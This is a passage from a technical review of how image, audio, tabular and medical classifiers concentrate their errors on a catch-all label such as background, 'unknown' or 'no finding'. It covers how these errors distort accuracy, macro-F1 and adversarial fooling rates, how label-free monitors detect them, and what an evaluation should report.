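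The most common cause of misses varied with the type of picture. On images from robots exploring underground, background accounted for 82.8% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94.6% of RetinaNet's. On pictures of books, bottles and cups that a person turned around in front of a robot, the most common cause was confusion with another target class. Its share was 44 percentage points higher than on COCO for Faster R-CNN and 55 points higher for RetinaNet. Miller and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few views like these. A bottle seen from an odd angle can still produce strong features, but they may fit "cup" better than "bottle".

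On a set of low-light photographs, background's share of the misses was slightly lower than on COCO, at 54.0% and 66.9%. The two sets also differ in their objects and scenes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of darkness.

Miller and colleagues suggest using Faster R-CNN's first network as a warning system, because it had marked a likely object in every case where the classifier then chose background. That result is weak evidence, because a miss belongs in this category only if a well-placed candidate region exists, and a region becomes a candidate only if the first network ranks it highly. Most of the 1,000 candidates contain no target, so warning about every candidate would be useless.

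### Missed objects in corrupted scenes

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, tested eight detectors for lidar, a laser scanner that represents a street as a cloud of points. They compared results on the same scenes with and without 25 simulated corruptions, each at five strengths. Recall for cars, the share of real cars that a detector found, fell by 9.5 percentage points on average, but by 24.9 points in rain and 36.2 in snow.

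Wrong labels increased only slightly, from 0.37% of predicted boxes in clean scenes to 1.34% in snow, the largest rise for any corruption. The published accuracy scores cover at most three labels (car, pedestrian and cyclist), so there are few labels to confuse.

The detectors did not treat all of the lost cars as background, however. In snow, boxes with the correct label in the wrong place rose from 9.8% to 20.0% of predictions, so the detectors responded to some of the cars they failed to locate properly. The benchmark also reports that "missed detections" rose by more than five points under some corruptions, but this figure measures false detections, because it is the share of predicted boxes that touch no real object.

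In *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, Borji (2020) found a similar shift for ordinary photographs. On normal pictures, boxes on background or on objects of another class reduced the detectors' accuracy more than misses did. When Borji blurred the pictures or turned them upside down, misses reduced accuracy the most. Borji analysed each label separately, so a dog that the detector labels "cat" can count as a missed dog. The result shows that detectors miss more objects when pictures are degraded, but not how many of those objects they treat as background.

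### False detections on background

Detectors also make the opposite error, drawing boxes where there is no target. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared three detectors of increasing accuracy. Most kinds of error became less frequent as accuracy rose, but false detections on background stayed about as common.

To test this further, they added 3,772 ImageNet photographs to the COCO test set. None of them contains any of COCO's 80 targets, so every box a detector draws on them is wrong. The table shows AP50, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall over all labels, using the same standard for a well-placed box as above.

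| Detector | AP50 on COCO | AP50 with the added pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 63.6 | 60.5 |
| RetinaNet | 60.9 | 56.9 |
| DETR | 63.8 | 59.5 |
| YOLOv9-E | 72.8 | 65.7 |
| RT-DETR | 72.8 | 65.0 |
| DINO | 77.2 | 74.4 |

All 26 standard detectors tested lost accuracy, and some of the newer ones lost more than Faster R-CNN. Low-scoring boxes barely affect AP50, so the drop comes mainly from confident mistakes. When Liu and colleagues ignored all boxes scoring above 0.3 on the added pictures, YOLOv9-E recovered most of its loss on a stricter version of AP50.

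The test shows that many detectors share the same weaknesses. The size of the drop does not measure how often such mistakes happen in ordinary scenes, because Liu and colleagues chose pictures on which another strong detector, Co-DETR, had already drawn a false box.

These errors can also concentrate on an ordinary label. Detectors often labelled koalas, sea lions and dugongs "bear", and Liu and colleagues kept only the dugongs so that one kind of mistake would not dominate the test. A dugong is background by COCO's definition, but its features are strong and resemble those of a target. Detectors seem to label objects with weak features as background much more reliably than they do unfamiliar objects with strong ones.

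Some recent detectors accept any list of label names as text, so a user can add "dugong". Including the names of all 50 added categories raised AP50 on the extended test only from 57.4 to 58.1 for one version of YOLO-World, and lowered it from 71.0 to 66.9 for Grounding DINO. Raising the minimum score would remove some false boxes from any detector, but the detector would also treat more real objects as background.

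### Teaching a classifier to reject unfamiliar inputs

An ordinary classifier can also have a background class, which it learns from examples of things it should reject. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, tested how well this works on kinds of input not seen in training. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as the examples to reject.

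They compared the background class with two losses that add no extra label. The first, the Entropic Open-Set loss, treats digits as usual. For a letter x, the loss is

−(1/C) Σ log p(c | x), summed over the C known classes c,

which is smallest when every class has the same probability. With ten digits, an even prediction of 10% each has a loss of 2.30. A prediction of 91% for one digit and 1% for each of the others has a loss of 4.15. The network therefore learns to be unsure about letters, and a minimum probability can then reject them.

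The second loss, called Objectosphere, also controls the length of the feature vector F just before the logits. It adds

λ · max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)² for a digit and λ · ‖F‖² for a letter.

The first term pushes the features of digits beyond a minimum length ξ, and the second shrinks those of letters towards zero. The theory behind this loss assumes a final layer without bias terms, so features of zero give every class the same logit and no label is favored. In the networks that revert to a constant answer, the final layer has bias terms, which determine the label as the features shrink.

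The table shows the share of digits that the network accepted and classified correctly when the threshold let through one unfamiliar input in a thousand.

| Method | Devanagari characters | Letters in other typefaces | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum probability only | 0.0% | 34.0% | 86.2% |
| Background class | 44.0% | 71.8% | 95.5% |
| Entropic Open-Set loss | 87.5% | 85.8% | 97.9% |
| Objectosphere loss | 91.1% | 89.7% | 97.4% |

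The background class helped in every case, but the two losses did better. Dhamija and colleagues argue that a background class forces the features of all unfamiliar inputs into one region, even those that share features with a known class. In their plots, most Devanagari characters fell into the background region, but many overlapped with the digits, and the network classified some of these as digits with high confidence.

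The gains were much smaller on photographs. A larger network learned to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 labels and reject some of the categories in CIFAR-100. Tested on other CIFAR-100 categories at the same threshold setting, it correctly accepted 7.1% of the CIFAR-10 pictures using only a minimum probability, 16.0% with a background class and 25.8% with the best version of the new loss. When the unfamiliar inputs were pictures of house numbers, the background class made almost no difference (30.2%, compared with 29.5% using only a minimum probability).

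The results depended on which examples the network learned to reject. Training with letters also protected the digit network against photographs, but training with photographs did not protect it against letters. Photographs look so different from digits that a network can probably separate them by texture alone, without learning what distinguishes a "5" from an "S". A background class therefore covers inputs like its training examples, and perhaps inputs that are even less like the known classes. The keyword spotter had the same limitation, since it recognised rotor noise as "silence" only after training on similar noise.

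### "No finding" in medical images

Programs that look for disease in chest X-rays often include a catch-all label, "no finding". In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set it to "yes" whenever none of the disease labels was positive, even if the report called a disease uncertain or did not mention it. The network estimates a separate probability for each label, so "no finding" does not compete with the others as "background" does in a softmax classifier.

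A false "no finding" can do more harm than a wrong diagnosis. A patient with the wrong diagnosis still sees a doctor, who may notice the mistake, but a program that sorts patients by urgency moves a patient labelled healthy down the list. The tissue classifier that labelled every tumour "normal" after adaptation is an extreme example of this error.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained networks on three public collections with 707,626 X-rays in total. They measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a disease whom the network labelled "no finding":

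P( predicted "no finding", given a disease and membership of group s ).

In the collection with the most detailed patient data, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. In one of the other collections, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, but that collection came from a research hospital that admits only patients with illnesses under study, and few of its test images were of patients over 80.

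Patient groups with more false "no finding" labels also tended to have fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the network errs towards "healthy" for these patients, because random errors would have raised both rates.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, point out that differences in how common disease is can produce the same pattern. In one of the collections, "no finding" applies to 7% of white women over 40 and 21% of Black women under 40. Suppose an X-ray shows features that are three times as common in people without a disease as in people with one. The probability of "no finding" is then

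(0.07 × 3) / (0.07 × 3 + 0.93) ≈ 18%

in the first group and 44% in the second. With a single threshold of 30%, the program labels only the second patient "no finding". It will therefore miss more of the sick patients in that group, even though both probabilities are correct.

This can happen only if the network can infer the patient's group from the X-ray. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, showed that the features of one such model contain this information. A simple classifier using these features scored 0.94 at identifying patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 at identifying Black patients, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

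Bernhardt and colleagues also question the labels, because doctors may have overlooked disease more often in some groups. If so, a network that correctly detects the disease would seem to make mistakes, while one that copies the doctors' errors would seem accurate. Random splitting gives the training and test data the same errors, so the test cannot reveal them. The labels were also extracted from written reports by a program. When researchers compared such labels with radiologists' own, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for "no finding" was only 0.76.

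Yang and colleagues (2025) answer part of this criticism. They tested a model trained on X-rays and reports, without separate disease labels, on 666 X-rays that radiologists had labelled. For three conditions, the model was about as accurate as three other radiologists or better, but its rates of missed disease differed more between groups than the radiologists' did. The radiologists read the same images, so harder cases in some groups cannot easily explain the model's larger gaps. Differences in how common the diseases are in each group could still contribute.

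The false "no finding" labels followed the earlier pattern and, in the largest collection, were more frequent among women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40. Among women with a disease, the rate differed by around 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. *Evaluate underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis bias of deep learning model* (2023), a glaucoma study, also found differences by sex and age, and suggests that severe imbalance in the training data may push predictions towards the majority class.

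The remedy depends on the cause. If the groups differ only in how common disease is, developers can reweight the training data or set a separate threshold for each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that separate thresholds require knowing each patient's group and are unreliable for small groups. Neither method helps if doctors systematically overlooked disease in some patients. In that case, Bernhardt and colleagues think relabeling the data is the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one.

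## How concentrated errors distort accuracy and attack scores

A classifier that gives one label far too often is still right whenever that label is the true one. Its accuracy therefore depends on how common the label is in the test set. Attack scores depend on this too, because a perturbation that pushes inputs towards one label rarely changes the label of inputs that already have it.

### Accuracy after a partial collapse

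Suppose a classifier with accuracy A begins to give label c to a fraction q of its inputs, whatever they contain, and handles the rest as before. Let s be the share of inputs whose true label is c. The classifier is right on a share s of the diverted inputs and on a share A of the others, so its new accuracy is

A′ = (1 − q) · A + q · s.

Take a voice-command classifier with twelve labels that recognises 90% of the recordings of each label. A faulty microphone then makes it answer "unknown" for half of all recordings. If 60% of the recordings really belong to "unknown", the new accuracy is

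0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.75.

Recall for "unknown" has risen to 95%, while recall for each of the other eleven labels has halved to 45%. Balanced accuracy, which counts every label equally, is

(0.95 + 11 × 0.45) / 12 ≈ 0.49.

An accuracy of 75% looks like a moderate loss, but the device now misses more than half of all commands.

Accuracy changes by q · (s − A), so it doesn't have to fall. If 90% of the recordings belonged to "unknown", accuracy would stay at 90%. If 95% did, accuracy would rise to 92.5%, although the device would miss just as many commands.

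*When to Trust a PFN* derives the same formula for tabular data that mixes familiar records with records so unfamiliar that the model gives them all one label. In one test, a model that predicted income from census records was given labelled examples of men only, yet it was right for 82.0% of men and 91.4% of women. The paper attributes this to fewer women in these records having high incomes, so a constant answer of "low income" would be right more often for them. The paper doesn't report how often the model gave that answer, so the result illustrates the formula but doesn't test it. On another dataset, the accuracy of a model that predicted forest types fell from 90.4% to 6.9% on land at different elevations.

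The formula assumes that the diverted inputs are a random sample. Real corruption may divert hard inputs first, including some that the classifier already got wrong, and accuracy then falls less. One equation holds in every case:

new accuracy = old accuracy − share that went from right to wrong + share that went from wrong to right.

In the voice-command example, 18% of recordings go from right to wrong and 3% go from wrong to right, which gives the same 75%.

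Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, kept these two groups apart. They gave 13 models multiple-choice questions about pictures with 19 types of corruption. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy because the models happened to correct some wrong answers, while their predictions became less reliable on questions they had originally got right. The results show that gains on some questions can hide losses on others, but not how often this happens with ordinary questions, because the 849 tested were ones on which corruption tended to change the answer.

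### Equal scores, different harm

A test set with the same number of examples for each label removes the effect of the label mix, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy. But neither score depends on which wrong labels the classifier gives.

Three hypothetical classifiers are tested on the same 1,200 recordings, 100 for each of twelve labels (ten commands, "unknown" and "silence"). Each classifier recognises half of the recordings of every label, so each makes 600 errors.

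- The first scatters its errors, so that every label receives 50 of them.
- The second labels 550 recordings "unknown" by mistake. It mislabels the other 50, which really are "unknown", as "silence".
- The third makes the same errors as the second, with "left" in place of "unknown".

| | Scattered errors | Errors on "unknown" | Errors on "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
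| Recall of each label | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Macro-F1 | 50% | 61% | 61% |
| Lowest precision of any label | 50% | 8% | 8% |
| Effective number of wrong labels | 12 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Wrong commands carried out | 500 | 0 | 550 |

The second device never carries out a wrong command, while the third does so 550 times. None of the first five rows distinguishes them unless the evaluation also reports which label has low precision.

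Macro-F1 gives the classifiers with concentrated errors a better score than the one with scattered errors. The F1 score of a label is

2 × correct predictions / (recordings of the label + predictions of the label).

The second classifier scores 100/700, or 0.14, on "unknown". It scores 100/150, or 0.67, on each of the ten commands, because it never predicts a command by mistake. The ten improved scores affect the average more than the one very low score.

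Total collapse has the opposite effect. A classifier that always answers "unknown" has a macro-F1 of 1.3%, compared with about 8.3% for random guessing, although both have an accuracy of 8.3%. A change in macro-F1 alone therefore doesn't show whether errors have become more concentrated.

The precision of each label shows which labels receive the wrong predictions, but it also depends on how common each label is in the data. In the microphone example, the precision of "unknown" is about 74% when 60% of the recordings belong to that label. The same faulty classifier has a precision of about 15% for "unknown" on a balanced test set, where every label is equally common. Both figures assume that the classifier's original errors were spread evenly. A fault that causes obviously low precision in a balanced test can therefore leave precision looking acceptable in everyday use.

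Recall does not depend on the mix, provided that the recordings within each label stay similar. Developers can therefore use it to estimate accuracy for any mix they expect:

accuracy = Σₖ (share of label k) × (recall of label k).

With the faulty microphone and only 30% "unknown" recordings, this gives 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.60.

The entropy of the wrong labels measures concentration directly, but it ignores the number of errors. A classifier that makes only three errors, all of them "left", has an entropy of zero.

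### A rising average during a collapse

Benchmarks usually average accuracy over many corruptions, which can hide a large loss on a few of them. Kang and Guo report such a case for Tent, which adapts a network by making its predictions more confident. The table shows the accuracy of the CLIP vision transformer before and after adaptation on corrupted versions of three image collections.

| Test images | All 15 corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital effects |
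|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.2% → 62.0% | 44.7% → 24.0% | 63.6% → 65.5% | 76.5% → 84.8% | 55.8% → 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.8% → 38.0% | 22.1% → 8.1% | 38.4% → 41.9% | 49.2% → 51.7% | 30.0% → 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 24.5% → 25.2% | 11.9% → 6.1% | 21.4% → 23.9% | 38.1% → 39.0% | 23.5% → 26.9% |

Overall average accuracy rose on all three collections, but accuracy on noisy images fell by about half or more. Only three of the 15 corruptions are types of noise. On CIFAR-10, those three lowered the average by 4.1 points, and the other twelve raised it by 5.0. Tent would therefore greatly reduce accuracy for a camera that works mostly in poor light, where images are noisy, even though the first column shows a slight improvement.

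Two other models show the same pattern. SigLIP's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 59.0% to 59.9%, although it collapsed on six of the 15 corruptions. Its accuracy on those six fell by about 14 points, so its accuracy on the other nine must have risen by about 11 points on average. EVA-CLIP's average rose from 81.1% to 81.7%, although it collapsed on one corruption, where its accuracy fell by almost 30 points. Average accuracy over all corruptions therefore rose for three of the six models that collapsed on at least one.

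Averages over time have a similar weakness. Kang and Guo score each method on the whole stream of test images, including the first batches, when the network has barely changed. Under Gaussian noise, Tent eventually gave every CIFAR-10 image the same label, which is right 10% of the time. Suppose a network is right on 40% of images in the first half of a test and 10% in the second. Its score is 25%, but a user who keeps running it gets 10% accuracy. Accuracy on the last few batches is a better guide to later accuracy.

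### Fooling rates by class

Vadillo and colleagues measured how often each universal perturbation fooled the classifier on recordings of each true label. The perturbations rarely changed the classifier's prediction for recordings of the dominant class, and they changed it for only 11% to 18% of "silence" recordings. Vadillo and colleagues therefore averaged the results in three ways.

| Recordings in the average | Mean fooling rate | Highest of the ten perturbations |
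|---|---|---|
| All labels | 37.9% | 46.3% |
| Without the dominant classes | 41.7% | 50.8% |
| Without the dominant classes and "silence" | 45.0% | 54.8% |

Even the last row averages over labels with very different results. The most effective perturbation, which sent most errors to "left", fooled the network on none of the "left" recordings, 39% of the "stop" recordings and 67% of the "no" recordings.

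Which row to use depends on the question. The rates for the commands themselves measure how easily an attacker can block spoken commands. Measuring how often a device's output would change requires all the labels, weighted by how often they occur. An always-on microphone picks up "silence" most of the time, so leaving that label out would overstate the effect.

The exclusions also make perturbations harder to compare. Each perturbation has its own one or two dominant classes, so the second and third rows average over different labels for different perturbations. Publishing the rate for every label avoids this problem.

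A dominant class also limits how high a fooling rate can go. If a perturbation sends every input to label c, the fooling rate is

1 − (share of inputs that already had label c).

A perturbation that pushes every image toward the same label can have a fooling rate (the share of predictions it changes) of at most 91.7% when the classifier originally predicts twelve labels equally often, and at most 50% when it predicts two. A perturbation that made a tissue classifier call every image "normal" would cause it to miss every tumour, but the fooling rate would be only about 50% if half of the original predictions were already "normal".

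The label mix can change the score of the same attack even more. Suppose a perturbation changes 45% of recordings with other labels to "unknown" and leaves those already labelled "unknown" unchanged. Its fooling rate is 41% on an even twelve-label test and 18% if 60% of the recordings were already labelled "unknown", although it blocks the same proportion of commands in both cases.

A fooling rate doesn't translate directly into lost accuracy either. Vadillo and colleagues counted only recordings that the network had classified correctly before the attack, which were 85.5% of the total. With a fooling rate of 37.9%, about 53% of all recordings keep their correct label. The perturbation may also correct some earlier mistakes, for instance by moving a misclassified "left" recording to "left". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who worked on images, counted every changed label, including changes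 from one wrong label to another, so the two groups' rates measure different things.

### Labels left out of targeted tests

The score of a targeted attack depends on which target labels the researchers choose. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked an early speech-command network without access to its internal calculations. Their program made many slightly noisy copies of a recording and kept mainly those for which the network gave the target label the highest probability. It then combined and randomly altered these copies, and repeated the process up to 500 times.

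Researchers took 50 recordings of each of ten commands and tried to turn each recording into each of the other nine commands. The attack succeeded in 87% of the 4,500 attempts. In a separate test, listeners still heard the original word in 89% of cases.

Alzantot and colleagues left "silence" and "unknown" out of this test, so their score measures how often an attacker can replace one command with another, which is usually the most dangerous outcome. It doesn't measure how often an attacker can make the device ignore a command or act when nobody has given one.

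Twelve labels allow 132 combinations of true label and target, and the test covered 90 of them. The overall success rate would be 91% if the attack always worked on the other 42, and 75% if it worked on half of them. Results for universal perturbations suggest that the two catch-all labels could differ. When Vadillo and colleagues built these perturbations to resemble a chosen label, the fooling rate was 30.3% for "unknown" and 17.9% for "silence". Attacks tailored to single recordings may behave differently.

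Alzantot and colleagues also report a 100% success rate when any wrong label counted, but not which labels the network gave.

### Monitoring predicted labels

All these scores require true labels. Once a classifier is in use, true labels often arrive late or only for some inputs, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out. Developers can still count the predicted labels and compare the counts with those from a period when the classifier worked well.

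If a fraction q of inputs starts going to label c, the share of predictions with that label changes from n to

(1 − q) · n + q.

Suppose a classifier normally predicts "left" for 8.3% of inputs, and a fault diverts 5% of all inputs to that label. The label's share of predictions rises to 12.9%. In a sample of 1,000 independent predictions, chance alone typically moves the share by about 0.9 points, so a rise of 4.6 points is easy to detect.

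If the same fault sends inputs to "unknown", which already makes up 60% of predictions, the share rises only to 62%. Chance moves this share by about 1.5 points in a sample of the same size, so the fault could go unnoticed. Monitoring is therefore weakest for a common catch-all class, which can also receive many wrong predictions without much loss of accuracy.

Counting the predictions for each label also doesn't reveal errors that cancel out. If a classifier labels 100 "left" recordings "right" and 100 "right" recordings "left", the total for each label stays the same.

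A monitor that tracks predictions can also raise a false alarm when the real mix of labels changes. A voice assistant picks up more silence at night, for example, and a clinic may see more pneumonia in winter. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a change in predictions does not by itself show that a model is performing worse. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) similarly criticizes monitors that look for changes in the input data, because they also react to harmless changes.

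### Combining two warning signs

*When to Trust a PFN*, published in November 2026, tries to separate harmful changes from harmless ones in tabular data. Its monitor, CALD, first looks for a shift in the model's features:

1. Take a small set of familiar records with known labels, and a batch of new records without labels.
2. Briefly retrain the last layers of the model with two aims: to stay correct on the familiar records and to move away from its own earlier predictions on the new ones.
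3. Record the final loss on the familiar records. If the new records resemble them, the two aims conflict and the loss stays high. If the new records have very different features, the aims conflict less and the loss is lower.
4. Raise an alarm if the loss falls below the lowest 5% of values from earlier runs in which both sets were familiar.

The second warning sign is a drop in the model's average confidence. The paper assumes that confidence matches accuracy on both familiar and very unfamiliar records, so average confidence falls by

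q · (A − s),

which is exactly the loss of accuracy in the earlier formula. For the faulty microphone, confidence would fall from 0.90 to 0.75, together with accuracy.

The combined monitor raises an alarm only when both signs are present. The paper reports tests of the monitor on 15 datasets and defines a harmful change as one that lowers accuracy by more than about 4.8 points. The table averages the results over the harmless and harmful datasets.

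| Rule for an alarm | Silent after harmless changes | Alarm after harmful changes |
|---|---|---|
| Feature shift | 50% | 80% |
| Drop in confidence | 76% | 97% |
| Both | 83% | 77% |

Requiring both signs removed many of the false alarms raised by the feature shift alone, with little loss in detection. But the drop in confidence alone did better overall than the combination, catching far more harmful changes with only a slightly higher false alarm rate. The advantage of the feature test is a proven limit of about 7% on false alarms when the data have not changed, which also holds for the combined monitor.

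On records from a bank's marketing campaign, the combined monitor raised a false alarm 77% of the time, although accuracy had fallen by only 4.4 points. The second sign could not prevent these alarms because the model had become much less confident on those records.

Neither sign includes a count of the predicted labels. A network that has collapsed under Tent predicts one label with near certainty, so its confidence rises instead of falling, and the combined monitor would probably miss the collapse. Such a count would reveal it immediately.

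Further tests in the paper changed one thing at a time. When the researchers altered the mix of classes, the feature monitor reacted strongly on seven of ten datasets, although accuracy hardly changed. When they reassigned the true labels without changing the records, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points, but the monitor barely reacted on nine datasets. No monitor without true labels could have detected the reassignment, because the model's inputs and outputs did not change.

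Vadillo and colleagues showed that an attacker can make a classifier's errors follow a chosen label distribution, so a normal-looking histogram of predicted labels proves little.

### How many true labels a check needs

Some true labels are therefore necessary, and *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many. It studies classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of one. These sets may contain the true label 90% of the time on average but still repeatedly miss it for a rare class, so the paper requires 90% for every class separately.

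They prove that even unlimited unlabelled data from a new setting is not generally enough to determine how large the sets must be. Two settings can have identical inputs but different true labels. A rule that uses only the inputs must treat both settings alike, so it either fails in one of them or returns needlessly large sets in the other. Further assumptions, such as that only the class frequencies have changed, can solve this problem.

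With labels, their method needs at least m examples of each class, where m is the smallest whole number for which

(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ / (2K).

K is the number of classes, α is the share of failures allowed in each class, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails for at least one class. For twelve classes, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the minimum is 59 examples per class, or 708 in total. With fewer examples of a class, the method can keep its guarantee for that class only by including its label in every set.

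Collecting these examples takes longer when one label dominates. If 60% of recordings are "unknown" and the other eleven labels share the rest equally, each of the eleven makes up about 3.6% of recordings. Someone would have to listen to about 1,600 recordings on average to find 59 examples of a given command.

A quicker first check is to sample recent predictions of whichever label has become more common. If 25 of 50 "unknown" answers are actually commands, the precision of that label is about 50%, with a typical sampling error of 7 percentage points. This shows that the classifier is labeling many commands as "unknown", but not which other labels it also gets wrong.

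### What an evaluation should report

- The confusion matrix, or at least the recall and precision of every label, on clean and on degraded or attacked inputs.
- The label mix of the test set, and the accuracy to expect with the mix in actual use.
- The name of the label that receives the most errors, its share of them, and the effective number of wrong labels.
- Results for each corruption separately and, for a network that adapts, accuracy and top-class share at the end of the stream.
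- For attacks, the fooling rate for each true label, the inputs that count towards it, and any labels or targets left out.
- The number of wrong actions and the number of missed ones, if the classifier controls a device or sorts patients.
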